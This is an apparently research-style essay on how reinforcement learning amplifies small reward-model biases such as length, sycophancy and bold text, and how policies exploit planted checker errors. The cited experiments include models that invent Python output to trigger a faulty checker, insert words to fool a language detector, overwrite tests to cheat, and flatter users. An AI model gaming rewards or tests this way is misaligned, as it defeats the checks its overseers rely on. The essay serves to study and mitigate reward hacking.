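The paper's evidence for the preference itself is weaker. The reported significance test treats every rating as independent, although the same people rated many pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also estimates that raters chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4 percent of the time. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. When that abstract contained "nuanced," the word with the largest increase, raters chose it only 46.6 percent of the time. The experiment also involved no training, and the two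 Llama versions differ in more than preference training.

A slight preference for a phrase in the data doesn't always make a model use it much more often. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than," which is about seven times as common in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 ones. In the preference data for Tülu 3, responses with the phrase had 1.09 times the odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. This is equivalent to winning about 52 percent of comparisons, nearly the same preference as in Juzek and Ward's experiment. But when Tülu 3 8B wrote papers from real titles and abstracts, it used the phrase no more often after preference training and RL than after SFT. The model used it fewer than 30 times at each stage, which is too few to rule out a modest rise but enough to make a tenfold rise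 very unlikely.

A similar construction did become more common in the same family of models. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted uses of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y." The construction was about 15 percent more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in Tülu 3's preference data, and the model used it more after preference training. The open models they tested still used it much less than commercial models did. Peng and colleagues note that these comparisons are observational and can't show which stage or data caused the rise.

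Training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before instruction and preference training and none afterward. GPT-4.1 used 10.62. The paper attributes the difference between the models to each company's RLHF, but the models also differ in many other ways.

### Rare, but only a few tokens long

Bold text appeared in about one in 270 of the starting policy's responses, slightly less often than the derivations in the earlier example, which appeared in one in 200. After training on 60,000 prompts, it appeared in about a quarter of responses. So if the derivations failed to spread under a comparable reward gap, their low initial frequency wouldn't be enough to explain why. The easy-behavior reading also can't depend on a behavior already being common in the policy, as long answers and agreement are.

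The new cases also involve features that have little to do with quality. Mentioning a goblin is unlikely to make an explanation more accurate, and bold text leaves the wording unchanged. These cases somewhat favor the fine-resolution reading, because they show that RL can amplify fairly arbitrary details of a response. But these features take only a few tokens to produce and fit into answers on almost any subject, so they don't show that RL would amplify a behavior that was both rare and difficult. Experimenters who plant triggers in answer checkers can vary the difficulty directly.

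The selection effect described at the start applies to verbal tics too. Juzek and Ward searched for the words that increased most, and OpenAI investigated goblins after people noticed them. Zamaraeva and colleagues chose their phrase before looking at how Tülu 3's use of it changed, so they could find a preference that didn't become a habit.

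## Were the biases small in the units RL responds to?

People call the biases toward length and flattery small because raters show them only slightly. RL acts on rewards, however, and a preference that is slight among raters can be large by the time a reward model has learned it. Four measures of a bias are easy to confuse:

- the imbalance in the preference data, meaning how often raters choose the response with the feature when the other response lacks it
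- the matched-pair preference, meaning how often the reward model gives the version with the feature a higher score when two responses differ in nothing else
- δ/σ, the reward gap as a fraction of the reward spread, which determines how many rollouts it takes to tell the gap from noise
- δ/λ, the reward gap divided by the KL coefficient, which determines how far the feature would spread if training reached its optimum

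The resolution of RL is a value of δ/σ, so we can learn little about it from a slight imbalance in the data without also measuring the reward gap δ and the spread σ.

### From a 55.7 percent preference to a 300-fold change

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins a share q of comparisons has a reward advantage δ of log(q/(1−q)). The longer answer won 55.7 percent of the WebGPT comparisons, so δ is log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Singhal and colleagues trained with λ = 0.04, which makes δ/λ about 5.7. At the optimum, the odds of a long answer would rise by a factor of e^5.7, or roughly 300. A policy that began with equal numbers of long and short answers would then write long ones 99.7 percent of the time.

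| Raters choose the feature | Reward gap | Factor at λ = 0.1 | Factor at λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 55.7% | 0.23 | 10 | 300 |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 600 | 9 million |

Real runs usually stop well before reaching such optima. Singhal and colleagues made at most 200 updates, and PPO limits the size of each one. In Heckel and colleagues' idealized model, stopping early has the same effect as a larger λ. If a run ended when its effective λ was 0.4, the factor for WebGPT would be 1.8 instead of 300.

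The formula also assumes a fixed class of long answers, but the 55.7 percent comes from comparing two answers. Once a policy typically writes 200 tokens, a 150-token answer counts as short. The reward for extra length may shrink as answers get longer, since Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length only among short answers. A token limit eventually stops answers from getting longer.

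The rise in reward gives a rough idea of how close a run came to its optimum. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the optimal policy's average reward is σ²/λ higher than the starting policy's. The WebGPT policy gained 0.82, which at λ = 0.04 would be the whole available gain if σ were 0.18, but only 13 percent of it if σ were 0.5.

A data imbalance also gives only a rough estimate of a reward gap, because raters respond to everything else that differs between two answers. Suppose length adds 0.23 to the reward. In half the pairs, other differences raise the longer answer's reward by 2 relative to the shorter one, and in the other half they lower it by 2. The longer answer wins 90 percent of the first half and 15 percent of the second, or 52.4 percent overall. For the longer answer to win 55.7 percent overall, length would have to add about 0.53, more than twice the 0.23 that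 the simple conversion gives.

The conversion can also overstate the gap. Longer answers in the data may win because they contain more facts, but the policy's own longer answers may not contain more facts. For example, people wrote the answers in the Stack data, and an expert's long answer on a technical forum may differ from a short one in ways that a 7-billion-parameter model's long and short answers do not.

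The scale of the reward can change between the data and the RL stage. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the rankings, the win rates and δ/σ unchanged but make δ/λ ten times larger. Bradley–Terry training fixes the scale only if the reward model's confidence matches how often raters agree with it, and some developers rescale rewards before RL.

### What reward-model training does to a preference

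Some of the apparent growth of a bias inside a reward model comes from the model giving fixed scores. Even a reward model that exactly matched the raters' slight preference for length would score the longer of two otherwise identical responses higher every time.

Zhang and colleagues provide figures for one reward model, FsfairX, and the 700,000 preference pairs it was trained on. The table's win rate in the data is calculated as if no pair has the feature in both responses. If some pairs do, the true rate would be further from 50 percent.

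| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Win rate in the data | Reward model scores it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 58% | 95.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 49% | 28.5% |

The reward model kept the four features in the same order and moved each one further from an even split. Raters slightly disfavored one feature, exclamation marks, by half a percentage point, and the reward model developed a strong tendency to score them lower. The training data may not be the only cause, since a reward model also inherits associations from the language model it is built on. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that preference models mostly reuse concepts from pretraining instead of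 learning new ones. If so, a reward model would most easily rely on features that the pretrained model already represents clearly.

This arithmetic does not fully explain the length bias on WebGPT. Length had a correlation of 0.72 with reward, which shows that the reward model had learned length much better than whatever else the raters cared about.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and reward models on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a new plain version, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored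 it.

Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The −0.12 comes from people's judgments of the rewritten pairs, so it does not measure the imbalance in the training data. A reward model's judgments lack the randomness of human ones, which would make its correlations stronger than people's even if it had learned their preferences perfectly. But that can't explain why the correlations have opposite signs, with people slightly disliking the exaggerated versions on average and the reward model scoring them higher.

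The individual features behaved quite differently. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the response with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other response had none. On the rewritten pairs, where nothing else differed, the reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. The increase from 65.5 to 89.5 percent is therefore poor evidence that the reward models exaggerated the preference for lists, since people's preference also looked much stronger on the rewritten pairs, as expected from the example with length and quality.

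Jargon looks more like a mistake in learning. Raters chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time in the training sample, a gap of about 0.18. On the rewritten pairs, people were less favorable to jargon than the training data suggested, while the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time. Perhaps answers with jargon won in the training data because experts wrote them, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason why people favored jargon less on the rewritten pairs: it is easier to notice when everything else stays the same.

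The size of the sycophancy bias depended mostly on the type of scorer. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three commercial language models that the researchers used as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who uses such a judge in place of a reward model may therefore introduce a much stronger bias toward agreement than people have.

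### The well-known cases by each measure

For length, δ/σ can be estimated from the correlation with reward. If length and reward both follow bell curves, the longer half of the rollouts for a prompt outscores the shorter half by about 1.6σ times the correlation. On WebGPT, where the correlation is 0.72, the gap is about 1.15σ. The same calculation gives 0.9σ for Stack and 1.1σ for RLCD.

These gaps are large. By the earlier formula, the length gap would be about 4.6 standard errors from zero in one WebGPT update with 64 rollouts, so PPO did not need fine resolution to respond to it. Most of what made the original preference look small had disappeared before PPO started.

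For bold text, the change in the policy gives a lower limit on δ/λ. In the PPO run by Zhang and colleagues, the share of responses with bold text rose from 0.37 to 22.7 percent, which multiplied the odds by about 79. If all else was equal and the run did not overshoot its optimum, δ/λ was at least log(79), or 4.4. The KL coefficient λ started at 0.01. If it stayed there, the smallest gap δ that could explain the change is 0.044, equivalent to a 51 percent preference among raters. The gap must have been larger if the run stopped before reaching its optimum.

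| | Imbalance in preference data | Matched-pair preference | δ/σ | δ/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 55.7% on WebGPT | 60.1% in other models | about 1.15 on WebGPT, inferred | not reported; 5.7 if the data imbalance equals the gap |
| Sycophancy | up to about 56%, other features equal | not reported for false claims; agreement scored higher on 30–40% of prompts | not reported | not reported |
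| Bold text | at least 58% | 95.5% | not reported | not reported; at least 4.4 in one PPO run, inferred |
| Creature words | not reported | not reported; unmatched outputs with the words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | not reported | not reported |

The entries within a row often come from different studies, so they don't trace one bias through one training run. For length, raters chose the longer WebGPT answer 55.7 percent of the time, while the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored the wordier version of an answer 60.1 percent of the time. The 30–40 percent for sycophancy comes from responses that a model wrote separately, rather than minimal rewrites of the same response.

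Length is the only case with an estimate of δ/σ, and there the gap δ was larger than the spread σ. To support the fine-resolution reading, we would need a case where δ/σ was small and the behavior still changed, which newer reward models could provide. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 between length and reward. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.16σ, which would take roughly 1,400 rollouts to detect at three standard errors. If a policy trained on such a reward became much wordier, and the loss function was not the cause, that would be better evidence than WebGPT that RL responds to small gaps.

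### Biases become famous by being amplified

Even a complete table would not show how often RL amplifies a small bias, because the table includes only features that became common. Suppose one reward model has four biases of a given size and RL amplifies all of them, while another has 200 of the same size and RL amplifies four. Users would complain about four habits in both cases, although the amplification rate is 100 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second.

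Biases that make a feature rarer are even easier to miss. FsfairX gave lower scores to responses with exclamation marks, so a policy trained on its scores might use fewer of them, and few users would notice.

Searching a reward model for biases before any RL avoids part of this problem. In the automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, a language model examined sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might explain the scores. The researchers tested each proposed feature on matched rewrites, kept those that the reward model favored and a language-model judge disfavored, and asked for variations on them. They searched 20 topics, from Python debugging to dream interpretation, and found 17 candidates in seven topics. Ten of the candidates held up on new prompts.

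The triple spaces between words came from a chain of such variations. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to proposals of spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spacing and finally triple spaces. On questions about political opinions, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on which model did the rewriting. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of that size means raters would choose the oddly spaced response 73 to 78 percent of the time. The judge chose it 2 percent of the time.

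This bias is very large when measured by δ/λ. At λ = 0.04, a gap of 1.2 would multiply the odds of triple spaces by e^30, or about ten trillion. The optimal policy would then use them almost always, even if the starting policy did so only once in a billion responses. But a real run would have no such response to learn from. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found triple spaces in 0.0 percent of the ordinary responses they checked.

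The gap also changed sign between topics. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.4 when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed, but lowered it by 2.3 for short scientific explanations and by 3.7 for workplace emails. The average gap over the 20 topics, weighted equally, was only 0.07. A policy that used triple spaces everywhere would gain very little, and one that used them selectively would have to learn on which topics they raised the reward.

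Format biases can depend on the topic too. For the same reward model, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found an average gap of 0.39 for bold text on a broad mixture of prompts. The gap for lists was 0.02 on that mixture but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did not train a policy on these rewards, so their search can't show how many of the biases would have spread. They warn that a policy may never learn some of them, because the text is too different from what it normally writes. Several of their candidates would be useful to test. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 and takes only a few tokens, but none of the sampled responses did it. Telling a conspiracy theorist that vigilance shows responsible skepticism raised the reward by 0.2 to 1.1, and a third of the sampled responses on that topic already did it.

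Automated searches have their own selection effect. When the researchers planted preferences for affirmative openings, section headers and lists, the step that proposes features worked best on features that were present in some samples and absent from many others, and it tended to miss very rare and very common ones. Trying variations can uncover features that no sample contained, as it did with triple spaces, but the list is still not a random sample of a reward model's biases.

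*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes another search that proposed six candidate biases from 50 scored pairs of responses. To test whether such candidates were useful, the researchers had GPT-4o add a suspected bias to the rejected response in a pair, without changing its substance, and fine-tuned the reward model on the result. This made the reward model more robust to superficial cues, but it doesn't show whether a policy would have exploited them.

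*BiasReducer* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct policies with GRPO, once on scores from an ordinary reward model and once on scores from a version edited to reduce its biases. The edited rewards produced less verbose and less sycophantic policies without lowering response quality. This supports a causal link from the reward model's biases to the policy's behavior, but only for verbosity and sycophancy, which were already well known.

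Biases that RL does not amplify in one run may still matter in another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers listed the behaviors a policy had exploited and trained a new reward model to resist them. The new model was about as accurate as the old one, and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different behaviors. Some of these weaknesses may have been in the original reward model but gone unexploited because other behaviors raised the reward more easily. Retraining may also have created new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a descendant of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, and it scored responses with lists higher 84 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for the original.

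## Which biases does RL exploit, and which does it leave alone?

Researchers can find a reward model's biases by searching for them, but they have to train a policy to see which ones it will exploit. They have therefore planted known errors in rewards and trained policies on those flawed rewards. Most of these experiments use problems with checkable answers, so the researchers can still measure the true success rate when the reward is wrong.

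### How much random noise can RL tolerate?

A checker can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). If its mistakes are otherwise random, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers to

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

of its original size. According to Gupta and Joshi, experiments on code generation broadly fit this rule. Policies learn when the result is positive, drift when it is zero and get worse when it is negative, although false positives do more harm than the rule implies.

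*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions counted as wrong and every wrong answer as right. The model still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, a mathematics test. With rewards reversed on half the questions, the rule gives zero, and training collapsed.

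Tolerating reversed rewards on 40 percent of questions doesn't require fine resolution. A question with both right and wrong answers pushes the policy toward the right ones with probability 0.6 and away from them with probability 0.4. The average push is 0.2 of its full size, with a standard deviation of 0.98, so about 216 such questions put it three standard errors from zero. The training set had 57,000. Reversing 49 percent would be a harder test, because the average push would be only 0.02 and reaching the same threshold would take about 22,500 questions. Lv and colleagues raised the share in steps of ten points, so the average push fell from 0.2 to zero in one step.

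Noise may also do little harm because, as Lv and colleagues suggest, wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches something useful. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one proposal is that the model had already seen the test problems. A higher score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a policy learned from its reward. In the runs by Lv and colleagues, though, the collapse at 50 percent suggests that the remaining signal mattered.

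The rule doesn't predict Llama-3.1-8B's collapse at 30 percent. It gives a signal of 0.4 there, twice the signal that Qwen learned from. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weak reasoning, and the model also did poorly with clean rewards.

The pattern of the noise also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas reversing every reward in up to 15 percent of groups lowered them by at most 2. This may be because a group of answers that are all right normally produces no update. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, but flipping just one creates a difference that training acts on, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by the spread of the rewards.

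### Triggers in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 256 rollouts per step, four for each problem. The table shows the percentage of attempts at new problems that each model got right after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo 3 7B |
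|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21 | 16 |
| None | 86 | 94 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82 | 87 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84 | 80 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69 | 54 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64 | 54 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 1 | 2 |

With the "Certainly" trigger, the models opened with the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly. With the "python" trigger, they stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote Python-like code and made up its output. Once nearly every rollout contains the trigger, all the rollouts for a problem earn the same reward and learning stops. The arithmetic of the "Certainly" models therefore stayed at the level it had reached. The pattern for both triggers held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

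The number of errors a checker makes at the start of training poorly predicts how much it will harm the model. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but OLMo in particular ended up worse with it. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

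### Why did some phrases fail to spread?

To find out what separates harmless triggers from ruinous ones, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 more times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase had appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the starting model's responses. For each, they measured the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would have under a correct checker. It is positive if the phrase tends to accompany right answers.

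| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases that accompany right answers became more common, and accuracy stopped improving. "Reason step by" also became more common, because the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" did not, and the model learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct checker. The other runs showed the same trends.

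It is surprising that RL did not amplify "let me verify," because responses with the phrase always received a reward of 1, while the others averaged about 0.2 at the start. About 50 rollouts would be enough to detect this gap of nearly 2σ, and each training step used 256. The phrase is also short and can be used in the answer to any sum, so neither sampling noise nor the difficulty of using it explains the result.

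Competition with correct answers, which also earned a reward of 1, probably explains this. About 19 percent of the starting responses were right without the phrase, and only 6 percent contained it. If the policy could adjust each response separately, training would multiply the probability of all these responses equally, and the phrase would end up in about 24 percent of responses and "Reason step by" in about 42 percent. Instead, the first phrase disappeared and the second took over, so the parameters shared across responses must have turned a moderate difference into opposite outcomes.

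Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give an equation that shows how this can happen. They study a simplified policy that describes each response y by a list of features φ(y). Training changes the response's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, at the rate

π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here A is the advantage, and the sum runs over all other responses z. The product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive for similar responses and can be negative for dissimilar ones. A rare response contributes little to its own growth, so whether it becomes more common depends on the sum. If "let me verify" tends to occur in answers whose style differs from that of successful ones, training on the successful answers can suppress the phrase even though it always earns full reward.

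The trigger also loses value as arithmetic improves. When 90 percent of ordinary answers are right, the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1.

### A trigger that paid half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When the checker accepted a random half of the responses containing the word, the policy did not exploit the error and learned arithmetic with a slight delay. When the checker accepted 80 percent of them, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

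The difference in average reward explains this result more simply than the idea that randomness hid the trigger from the policy. In the first case, a response with made-up Python output received about 0.5 on average. Ordinary answers received 0.2 at the start, but they overtook the trigger once the policy got more than half of the problems right. When the trigger is rewarded 80 percent of the time, it remains an advantage until accuracy passes 80 percent, which is close to the 86 percent that Qwen reached with a correct checker. The unexploited trigger is therefore poor evidence about how well RL can detect a noisy bias, because the reward soon favored ordinary answers.

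### What makes a behavior easy?

A behavior may be easy to amplify because the policy already shows it often, one change produces it on every prompt, it takes few tokens, or it doesn't lower the quality of the answer. The cases covered so far tend to combine these properties, but the planted errors partly separate them.

A behavior's initial frequency clearly matters when it is zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the base models had no effect on it. Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect their simplified policy, even with exact gradients. But the required probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof allows for a slow start followed by rapid growth. The starting models rarely avoided English, but once nothing else earned reward, they still learned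 to get past the English-rejecting checker. Bold text also spread, though it began in only 0.37 percent of responses. Rarity delays amplification, and it can prevent it if a more common way of earning reward becomes dominant first.

A little prior exposure to cheating may not make models much more likely to learn it during RL. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which models could cheat by overwriting the tests. With RL alone, two of eight models learned to do so. Among models that first imitated examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, two of six did.

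RL can exploit a bias more easily when a single change, such as using the word "Certainly", works on every prompt. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, some programming problems had incomplete tests that let certain wrong programs pass. These errors were systematic, but exploiting them would have required a different wrong program for each problem, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps.

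But RL can also teach behavior that differs from problem to problem. Correct arithmetic requires a different answer each time, and training with clean rewards raised accuracy from about 20 to about 90 percent. The problems share a procedure that the policy can improve, and right and wrong answers differ by the whole reward. The easy-behavior reading therefore has to be that difficult behavior needs a larger reward gap, not that RL acts only on easy behavior.

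How reliably the policy can produce a behavior seems to matter much more than how many tokens the behavior changes. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, although this changes nearly every token. But when Egashira and colleagues accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, the checker's false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30 percent, because keeping a response within a narrow range of lengths is harder than writing more. The policy exploited an interval around 300 tokens most, about the length its answers would have reached anyway.

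A loss of quality isn't really a separate kind of difficulty, because if the reward measures quality, the loss already reduces the net gap in reward. "Python" spread despite destroying accuracy because the checker gave full reward to wrong answers. When Egashira and colleagues substituted a correct checker on every tenth step, models with a harmless trigger resumed learning, and most of them kept the trigger because it didn't lower their reward on those steps. With "python," preventing collapse took a correct checker on every second step.

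### Equal rewards for easy and hard behavior

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the same bonus for an easy behavior and a harder one. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave a reward of 0.5 for each one the response satisfied. When the starting policy satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the model sometimes learned only that one. In these cases, a reward of 1 for satisfying both constraints and 0 otherwise could teach both.

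So the model could satisfy the neglected constraint, but it didn't learn to do so when both constraints earned the same bonus. Under partial credit, most of the early reward goes to responses that satisfy only the easy constraint, and training reinforces everything about them, including their failure to satisfy the other. The all-or-nothing reward never reinforces those responses. Shang and colleagues prove that a common response with a mediocre reward can delay the learning of a rare, better one for an arbitrarily long time.

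This is the best evidence for the easy-behavior reading among these experiments, but the pattern didn't always hold. With some other pairs of constraints, partial credit taught both quickly even though their starting frequencies were very different, including pairs where the all-or-nothing reward failed. A longer run might also have taught the neglected constraint.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also gave the same bonus for different behaviors. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from an AI judge and added 0.5 for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The policies exploited six of the eight planted bonuses, and the rewarded features took off at very different times, from step 68 for blessings in health advice to step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. Features that tended to accompany good answers took off earlier. The odds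 of finding self-praise in a good answer were only about half the odds of finding it in a bad one.

Once a feature had taken off, its growth depended on how well the model could produce it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66 percent of the time for the format. The format was also the only exploited feature that gained less than 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after it took off. Difficulty slowed amplification here but didn't stop it, which fits a position between the two readings.

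### Does the size of the gap matter?

Most planted errors are much larger than the small reward-model biases whose amplification is puzzling. Changing a reward from 0 to 1 tests whether the policy can reach a behavior, but it gives little evidence about whether a gap of 0.05σ would be enough to change the policy. A few experiments vary the gap, but none makes it that small.

Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Larger bonuses sped up discovery but hardly changed how fast the format spread afterward. At every bonus size, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring responses. They conclude that difficulty limits growth more than reward size does.

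GRPO's division by the spread may explain part of this result. When a common feature earns a large bonus, the bonus creates much of the spread, so raising it also raises the number GRPO divides by. Suppose a quarter of the responses have the feature, and the judge's other scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 then increases δ/σ by only about 23 percent. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the increase is about 67 percent. This effect disappears for tiny bonuses, so the result doesn't show that the size of a tiny bonus is unimportant.

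Lv and colleagues used smaller bonuses in an experiment meant to test something else. They ignored whether answers were right and added 0.025 to the reward for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that," that appeared in a response. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose to 70 percent, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit. Each bonus was small only in absolute terms. If each phrase appeared independently in a quarter of the responses, one phrase would raise the reward by about 0.37σ, because little else affected the reward. Since all 40 phrases earned the same bonus, comparing how much each one spread would have been a useful test, but they report only the overall effects.

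In one case, RL exploited a sizable bias only weakly. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a certain kind of response that applied only when a document in the prompt contained a trigger. The reward gap was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding measures of the policy's behavior were only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper describes RL as a lossy channel that passes on 17 to 23 percent of the bias.

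That percentage compares a difference in reward with a difference in behavior, and the two have different units. If the second figure is a change in frequency, the result is roughly what the earlier formula predicts for weak optimization. At λ = 1, a gap of 0.48 would raise a feature's frequency from 50 to about 62 percent. The policy also had to learn to respond to the trigger rather than produce more of the favored response everywhere.

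A more direct test would vary the bonus from perhaps 0.02σ to 1σ for behaviors that differ in initial frequency and difficulty.

### When little else affects the reward

Noise isn't the only thing that can make a small gap ineffective. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a prompt hardly affects training if the policy's responses to it all earn nearly the same reward. The size of the gradient for a prompt is at most

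6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The limit applies to the exact gradient, so taking more samples doesn't help. It also applies when the rewards are uniformly bad.

Such prompts made up a considerable part of three of the seven datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. On a dataset of questions about stories, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards had a correlation of 0.48 with how much RL changed its average reward, and 0.05 with how much supervised training changed it. A brief round of supervised training before RL helped, apparently because it made good responses common enough to create some spread. On some datasets, RL reached 96 percent as much reward when this round used 1 percent of the prompts as when it used all of them.

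GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, so it can amplify a tiny bias as strongly as a large one if nothing else distinguishes the answers. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right and earn 1, and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for some stylistic feature. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the four favored answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages. A learned reward model seldom gives answers such similar scores, but a right-or-wrong reward with a small extra term often could on prompts that the policy already solves.

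### Can removing one bias amplify another?

A bias that RL leaves alone in one run may matter in the next if the developer changes the reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds per setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, RL changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

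Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and argue that the pressure to exploit length shifted to confidence. But the length penalty may also have favored confidence directly, because expressing doubt takes words. At 8 points per 100 tokens, omitting a ten-token caveat raises the reward by 0.8 points. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare the reward model's scores for confident and cautious answers of the same length.

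Sycophancy did not change significantly in the trained policies, although a length penalty could plausibly have encouraged it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

One planted error can protect against another. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the checker that rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and learned arithmetic after a delay. OLMo collapsed under the same combination. Chance also matters. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs against the same flawed judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Whether RL exploits a bias therefore depends partly on what else earns reward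 and on what the policy happens to try first.

### Few bits, well aimed

A speculative argument from information theory may explain why RL can change a model so quickly. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each carries up to about 17 bits. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore carries up to about 17,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit for a whole response. Yet RL sometimes produces large gains within tens of steps. The argument is that most of the information in text has little to do with any particular task, while the reward is entirely about success. If so, RL could make large improvements that take only a few bits to specify, given what the model already does, but it could not teach the model a language from scratch.

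The argument gives a rough measure of how easily RL can amplify a behavior. Making a behavior with probability p certain takes log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit if the behavior appears in half of all responses, 7.6 bits if it appears in one in 200, and 30 bits if it appears in one in a billion.

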